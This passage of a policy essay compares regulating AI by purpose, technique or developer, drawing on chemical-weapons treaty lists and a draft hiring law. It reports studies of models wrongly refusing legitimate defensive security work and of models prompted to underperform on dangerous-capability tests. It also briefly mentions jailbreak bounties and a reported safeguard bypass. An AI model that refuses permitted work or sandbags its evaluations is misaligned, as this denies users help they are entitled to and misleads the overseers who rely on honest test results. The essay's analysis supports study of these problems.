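Anthropic has since cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, through an August update, and said in September that users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer security interventions per session with Fable 5.1. For biology, it rewrote the classifier's rules to allow everyday health and classroom questions, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Security interventions fell partly because Anthropic decided to let Fable look for vulnerabilities. Since the reductions came at least partly from changing which subjects are permitted,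 they are weak evidence that the classifiers have become better at recognising bad intentions.

One advantage of filtering by activity over judging intent is that it can stop harm that no user intended, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in.

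### How often the filters are wrong

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured wrongful refusals on 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, and Llama 3.3, a downloadable model from Meta, refused 6.6%. Overall, the models refused 43.8% of requests to make a system harder to attack and no requests for log analysis. These models date from 2024, so the figures may not describe current ones.

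The refusals followed vocabulary and subject more than purpose. Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. The students who said this may have been asking for riskier things, but when the researchers rewrote the prompts without the statement of authorisation, refusals fell to 13.7%. The paper's 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a suspicious word and a claim of authorisation is much less reliable, because the other published percentages imply that it rests on only about ten prompts.

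A model can reasonably ignore a claim of authorisation, because an attacker can easily make the same claim. It is harder to defend a model that becomes more suspicious of people when they explain themselves, because this teaches honest users to say less.

Add-on defences can also be much too strict. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that one of them could make Google's Gemma model refuse more than half of a set of safe questions that only look dangerous. Defences that check requests against fixed rules were the most likely to refuse safe requests.

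*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. An unsafe answer scored zero, and a safe one scored up to 1 for helpfulness. The models averaged 0.42, and the best scored 0.56. Some models that looked safe on average often failed at least one version of the same task. General answers without instructions were also unsafe fairly often, which is a problem for OpenAI's method because it relies partly on such answers. Models did better when they helped with a safer task instead.

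GPT-5.4 worded the test prompts to reveal the user's purpose, so the scores measure only how models respond when the wording makes intent clear. A real attacker would hide that purpose by sending the benign version of the prompt.

Developers' figures for missed misuse have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests in one outside partner's test, and that more than 1,000 hours of attempts in a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak (a method that removes the safeguards across the board). The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. These results show that the filters are hard to break when the testers already know which requests are harmful. No one has a comparable rate for disguised requests in ordinary use, because developers can't count the ones they fail to detect.

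### Checking the person instead

A developer that can't tell from a message what the sender wants can try to find out who the sender is. In February 2026, OpenAI began a trusted access programme for security work, based on identity checks. By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and it offered vetted users a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

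Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 |

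Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply evidence of recent work. All tiers prohibit requests with "stated malicious intent". They also prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and some other activities, whatever the user's reason.

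Vetting uses a user's identity and track record as evidence of intent. This is better evidence than a purpose stated in a chat because a certificate or a year in business takes more effort to fake. But approved users can still start misusing the model or lose control of their accounts, so Anthropic also requires security controls and continues to monitor these users.

Even a user's nationality, which a passport can prove, can be hard for a developer to check, and no document proves intent. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

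### Who pays for the filters

People who do legitimate work without an institution behind them lose the most. An independent researcher who finds bugs for a living can apply for Defense Access but not for the tier that allows writing exploits, even if the software's owner has authorised the test. In an October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic added that it takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over access. A skilled defender may therefore lose out because of the country they work in. Axios reported in September that OpenAI has acknowledged its limits on Astra's security abilities will stop some legitimate defensive work.

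Pooling evidence across accounts reduces users' privacy, because the developer has to keep a record of what people asked. Since the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic has generally required 30 days of data retention for Mythos-class models, including for business customers, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. It says it logs every time staff look at the data and doesn't use the data to train new models. OpenAI has also worked on safeguards that use information from several conversations at once.

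To address the privacy problem, Anthropic designed a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. Automated monitoring runs there, and by default the customer does any human review. Anthropic planned to phase this in from autumn 2026 and has exempted some eligible customers from data retention in the meantime. The option is only for enterprise customers, so a hospital group may be able to keep its questions on its own systems, but a doctor with a personal subscription can't.

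None of these checks works on a model that people download and run on their own computers. The developer sees no requests, so it can't filter them, pool them or ask who is sending them. Training the model to refuse doesn't help much, since a little fine-tuning can undo it, so any rule for such a model has to apply before release.

This also limits what filters on hosted models achieve. The June suspension followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic then found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. One of the less capable models was Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has generally let people download its Kimi models. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the bypass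 was minor, but others can repeat the test.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, accepting that it would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. For these vulnerabilities, an attacker could switch to another model, while legitimate programmers would face the extra interruptions. The case for filtering is much stronger for abilities that only the most capable hosted models have, until a downloadable model has them too.

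## How can purpose and technique be combined in one rule?

A filter that can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a poisoner will sometimes block the wrong person. The diplomats who banned chemical weapons faced a similar problem, because many lethal substances also have ordinary uses. Under their treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, what is forbidden depends on purpose, while what inspectors check depends on lists of named chemicals.

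### A ban by purpose, checked by list

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, except those intended for permitted purposes such as industry, farming and medicine, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the *general-purpose criterion* (the term is unrelated to general-purpose AI). It covers weapons made from chemicals not yet invented, and from common ones such as chlorine, which water companies buy by the tonne. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, concluded in 2021 that a Syrian helicopter had probably dropped a cylinder of it on the town of Saraqib in 2018, and treated this as the use of a chemical weapon.

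The words "types and quantities" let inspectors judge a government's purpose by the chemicals it holds. A laboratory that tests antidotes needs very little nerve agent, so a government with fifty tonnes of it can't plausibly say that it is for research.

The three lists, called Schedules, name individual chemicals and families of chemicals. The annex containing them, which the Parliament of Canada reprinted in a bill, states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Governments use them to work out what to declare. A country may make Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may hold no more than a tonne in total. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), the country must declare a new facility at least 180 days before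 work starts, report on it every year and accept inspections. A secret stock of a Schedule 1 chemical therefore breaks the treaty even if nobody can prove what it was for.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar purpose test but no lists and no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Without these or a duty to declare anything, the treaty provided no routine way to look for the programme, though inspectors might not have found it.

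### Ten weeks after the update

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents. The Soviet Union had developed novichoks before the treaty took effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, but no Schedule listed them. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, reports that the OPCW's scientific advisers had looked into novichoks in 2011 and found nothing they could verify. The general-purpose criterion still covered the poison, but no laboratory had to declare it.

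The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding novichoks to Schedule 1 in October 2018. Russia proposed a rival set of additions, and after a year of objections the treaty's members adopted most of both proposals. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack. They were the first changes to the Schedules in 23 years.

The American, Canadian and Dutch proposal defined two families of chemicals by a shared core with variable side groups, which allows about 300 billion structures, not counting those with rings. Russia's proposal allowed seven structures in the same families. The members adopted the broad version, although critics, including Russia, said it might cover chemicals of fairly low toxicity.

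Even lists covering 300 billion structures missed a nerve agent. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on 20 August 2020 (OPCW, *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out*, 2020), about ten weeks after the update. Laboratories found a nerve agent with features of two newly listed groups, but OPCW (2020) confirmed that the chemical was not on the lists. One of those groups contained only one compound, so the group did not cover variations on that compound.

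Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. If the Chemical Weapons Convention had banned only listed chemicals, the poison used on Navalny would have been legal, but if it had relied on purpose alone, inspectors would have had nothing to count. Combining the two does not force a government to cooperate. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries put formal questions to Russia, which sent a long reply that, according to Kelle, did not address them.

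Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026) describes new OPCW guidance for companies that sell chemicals too common to restrict. The guidance helps them check customers and spot suspicious orders, much as AI developers now vet security researchers.

The treaty's way of inferring purpose from what someone possesses works badly for AI. Fifty tonnes of nerve agent are clearly meant for weapons, but the same AI model can write both a birthday poem and a fraudulent email. AI legislators therefore need other evidence of purpose, and they have proposed several ways of combining it with technical detail.

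### Annexes that somebody has to update

The design closest to the treaty puts the purpose in the statute and the technical details in an annex that an agency can amend. EU signature law similarly has a neutral rule for all signatures and a technical tier with stronger legal effect.

Its main weakness is that officials may not use the power to amend. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold, but the Commission does not appear to have done either. The 2026 changes to the Act came through ordinary legislation. Two years may be too short to judge, but the chemical Schedules went 23 years without a change, and the first change was prompted by an attempted murder.

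American drug law has a better record. The Drug Enforcement Administration can temporarily put a new drug on the most restricted list, and has done so for dozens of substances. In February 2018 it listed fentanyl-related substances as a class, seven years before Congress made the listing permanent. The agency can act without a vote by other governments, and it can learn from police seizures and overdose deaths when the list is out of date. An agency in charge of an AI annex would need a similar source of information, such as compulsory incident reports.

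An agency that can easily amend its list of regulated techniques can also expand its own authority. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this risk by stating what its lists are for. Officials who want to add a toxic chemical to Schedule 2 must consider whether its toxicity and other properties could enable its use as a weapon, according to the criteria reproduced in the *Annexure on Chemicals* from India's National Authority for the convention. An AI statute could likewise require the agency to explain how each technique it adds contributes to the harm the law is meant to prevent.

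### Named methods as a safe harbour

A *safe harbour* names a method without requiring it. Anyone who uses the method counts as having complied, and others may comply in another way if they can show that it works.

American health privacy law combines a purpose with a specific technique. A hospital may share patient records without permission once nobody can reasonably identify the patients. To meet that standard, it can ask a qualified expert to confirm that the risk of identification is very small, or it can delete 18 kinds of detail, including names, telephone numbers and street addresses. If it deletes the details, it must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. A small clinic can follow the list without hiring a statistician.

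Regulators wrote the 18 items in 2000, before anyone could search the web with a language model. A doctor's note saying that a patient fell from the town hall roof during a wedding contains none of the listed details, but a model could match it to a local news story in seconds. The "actual knowledge" condition helps little, because a hospital won't know that its patients can be identified if it never tries to identify them.

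The same thing could happen with AI. If a regulator named one watermark as sufficient and someone published a tool to remove it, image companies would stay protected until the regulator withdrew the method. They would also have little reason to develop a better watermark, since only the named one guarantees protection. Under the AI Act, companies that follow approved European standards are instead presumed to meet the matching requirements, but a regulator can try to rebut that presumption. This gives companies less certainty, but it does not protect them for long after everyone knows the method has failed.

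### Triggers that depend on tests

A *capability trigger* applies a rule to any model with a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It would cover a dangerous model that is efficient enough to fall below a compute threshold, and leave out a huge model that can't do anything dangerous. But the rule depends on a reliable test, and Wang and colleagues argue that a test of a general-purpose model may be a poor guide to its behaviour once someone fine-tunes it or rewrites its instructions.

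Test results also depend on how much computing power the tester uses. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, does better on many tasks when it has longer to work on an answer (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). A tester with a small computing budget may therefore underestimate what the model can do for an attacker with a large one.

Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of system on 1% of its attempts. A tester who runs 100 attempts has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of seeing no success and might report that the model can't do it. An attacker who runs 200 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. The tester would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

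Models can also be prompted to underperform. In 2024, researchers led by Teun van der Weij got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on general ones. This doesn't show that models underperform on their own, but a dishonest developer could use the same trick.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability trigger would reward developers for not testing their models for dangerous abilities, because a company that never tests never finds the fact that would bring it under the law. This objection is serious, but a different trigger, such as compute or spending, can make the testing compulsory, and the test results can then decide how strict the precautions must be. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulators might cautiously use a capability trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities.

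### Review dates and expiry clauses

People may still disagree when a rule comes up for its scheduled review. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention hold a review conference about every five years. Kelle urged them to use the May 2023 meeting to reaffirm that the general-purpose criterion covers more than wars between states, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

An expiry clause is stronger because the rule ends unless the legislature renews it. In 1994 the US Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons, some by model name and others by their features. A rifle with a detachable magazine was illegal if it also had at least two listed features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed the features and sold otherwise similar rifles. The ban was limited to ten years, and Congress let it expire in 2004.

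The clause removed a rule that manufacturers had learned to avoid, but nothing better replaced it. Renewal depended on how many members of Congress supported gun control that year, and the ban's technical faults were only part of the debate. This is a strong reason to let only the technical parts of an AI safety law expire. If a list of approved watermarks lapses, the duty to mark synthetic images can remain in force, and companies would then have to show that their own methods work.

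### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules for the most powerful AI should cover large developers as organisations instead of particular models or uses. Their proposal would not cover single-task software such as insurance claim systems.

They also criticize model-based triggers for reasons besides the difficulty of counting operations. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety monitoring, and neither danger is a property of a model. Dozens of small models working together might also be more dangerous than one large model that crosses a threshold. Automated research makes counting even harder. If a covered model designs a much more efficient architecture and engineers use it to train a small model below the threshold, legislators would have to decide whether the small model is covered too.

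They are just as critical of use-based triggers. In their view, an early Texas AI bill defined a "decision" so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules on uses would also put duties on people who can do nothing about the worst risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users probably can't detect this and may be deceived themselves.

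One proposal's sample trigger for regulation covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American law already regulates many banks by size, partly because financial products change faster than the institutions that sell them. A covered developer might have to report regularly on new dangerous capabilities in anything it is training, storing or using, so officials would not have to decide when a fine-tuned model counts as a new one. Such a law would cover Anthropic's efficient 2026 models no matter how few operations it took to train them.

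A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking law already deals with this by looking at who controls each company. The spread of dangerous abilities to smaller developers is a much bigger problem. If the cost of reaching a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that cost $1 billion to develop in 2026 would cost about $110 million in 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier, though they argue that the largest companies would still need special rules.

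The sample trigger sets a spending figure, but it also refers to a technique and a purpose, the two things it was meant to replace. It defines the relevant research as work on models, "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures", with the express or foreseeable aim of broad human-like abilities. Some description of the work is probably unavoidable, because a spending figure alone can't distinguish a billion dollars spent on AI from a billion spent on car engines. The word "comparable" gives courts room to include new methods.

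### When is it worth naming a technique?

Wang and colleagues prefer rules about uses and consequences, but would allow technical proxies on three conditions: technology-neutral rules are demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of naming the technology exceed the harm. They illustrate the conditions with different examples, so it helps to test the same three cases against all of them.

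| Case | Are neutral rules impractical? | Is the harm severe and traceable to the technology? | Do benefits exceed costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made without consent | Partly | Yes | Probably, for tools on a company's servers |
| Help with biological weapons | Largely | Severe, but the link is disputed | Probably, for the most capable models |
| Biased hiring | No | Serious, but the bias often predates the software | No |

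Neutral law can punish someone who makes a sexual image of a real person and order websites to remove it. But victims often find out only after the image has spread, and its maker may be anonymous. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest requiring image generators to have filters that block such images. The harm is well documented, and generators have made the images fast and cheap to produce. Filters will wrongly block some lawful images. Their benefit is clearest for online services, because people can remove them from a model they have downloaded.

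This supports naming a technique in what a rule requires more than in the conditions that trigger it. Britain's new offence already covers people who make these tools, and it doesn't name a method. A trigger limited to one kind of image model would give them a reason to switch to another. If filters stop working, a law whose trigger names no technique still covers the tool.

Biological weapons make the strongest case for a technical trigger, because punishment after a pandemic would be nearly useless. Wang and colleagues compare this with nuclear safety, where regulators impose very specific rules because contamination can't be undone. Neutral rules can still help. An attacker has to turn an idea into a living organism, which usually means dealing with suppliers and laboratories, and governments can require DNA sellers to screen their orders whether or not the customer used AI. How much AI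 adds to the risk is disputed. Wang and colleagues think the physical obstacles probably remain even if knowledge becomes easier to get, but they also warn that AI might help people work around controls on materials. Much of the burden of restrictions would fall on biologists whose legitimate questions get blocked. This case supports compulsory testing and safeguards for the most capable models, but only weakly supports restrictions on every biology tool.

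Proof that neutral rules are impractical is hard to demand when a catastrophe has never happened, because the clearest proof would be the catastrophe itself. A legislature would have to accept weaker evidence, such as evidence that nobody could compensate the victims or reverse the harm.

Biased hiring fails the first condition. A test based on effects works on the retail chain's screener whether its engineers used fine-tuning, retrieval or distillation, but they could evade a rule that named one of these methods by using another.

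### A draft for hiring software

A hiring law can apply regardless of the technique the software uses, and include a technical annex on testing because employers still need to know how to test their software. The following draft is only an illustration.

> **1. Scope.** This act covers any employer that uses software to find, score, rank, summarise or reject people for a job, whatever method the software uses.

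This clause covers all three of the chain's possible screeners and its competitor's hand-written filter. The word "find" covers searches of résumé banks, which New York's law leaves out, and "summarise" covers a recruiter who reads only an assistant's summaries. The clause is imprecise, since it also covers an employer who sorts a spreadsheet by years of experience. It also puts no duty on the software's maker, who may be the only one able to repair the software, so employers would have to require the maker's help in their contracts.

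> **2. Trigger.** The duties below begin when an employer has used such software on 200 people within twelve months.

The number comes from a statistical standard. If 30% of men and 18% of women get interviews, the gap is twice what chance would typically produce when there are about 100 applicants of each sex. With fewer applicants, an audit often couldn't tell bias from luck. Applicants to small employers would therefore lose the clause's protection and have only ordinary discrimination law. Even above the minimum, an audit could miss a smaller gap. A gap between 30% and 24% would meet the same standard only with about 440 applicants of each sex.

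> **3. Evidence.** For three years, the employer must keep each person's result, the software's version and settings, and the material the software drew on. The employer must also report each group's selection rate to the regulator every year. If one group's rate is below four-fifths of another's, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap, the employer must show that the software is necessary for the job.

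The chain's ratio is 0.6, so it would have to justify its program. The regulator would not need emails about what managers wanted, which an intent test would require. "The material it drew on" includes documents that the software retrieved, so an employer couldn't hide the old decisions in a database. The clause reduces applicants' privacy, because employers must ask for their sex and ethnicity and store the answers. Some applicants will refuse to answer, which makes the rates less reliable. An employer with a ratio of 0.81 would also escape having to justify its software under this act, because it would be above the four-fifths line, which US agencies adopted as a rule of thumb in 1978. In the United States, the clause might also face the constitutional objections that the Justice Department has raised against disparate-impact guidelines.

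> **4. Requirement.** The employer must test the software for such gaps before first use and after every significant change, and must correct or stop using software that fails. A test listed in the annex counts as a proper test unless the employer had reason to know that it failed to detect a gap.

The annex might begin with two tests. In one, the employer runs the software on at least 1,000 past applications and compares the results by group. In the other, it submits pairs of identical résumés under men's and women's names. The annex could require both because they find different faults. If the chain's program marks down anyone with a year out of work, changing the names makes no difference and the program passes the second test, but the first test would show that fewer women get through.

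Testing before anyone applies also helps an employer avoid New Haven's mistake of discarding real applicants' results. The clause offers less certainty than a full safe harbour, because an employer could pass both tests and still have to justify a gap that appeared later. "Significant change" is also vague, and employers will argue about whether a lower cut-off or a supplier's update counts.

> **5. Review.** The regulator must review the annex every two years against the selection rates that employers report. A listed test expires after four years unless the regulator renews it. The other clauses do not expire.

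The regulator can use the reported rates to notice when a test has gone stale. If 400 employers pass the name test and 60 of them later report gaps below the four-fifths line, while only 15 of 400 who used past applications do, the name test is probably missing something. The clause makes the rule less stable, since a company might build its testing around a method and then lose the benefit of using it. A regulator with too few staff might also let good tests lapse. Employers would still have to test, but they would also have to prove that their own tests were sound, which would cost them more.
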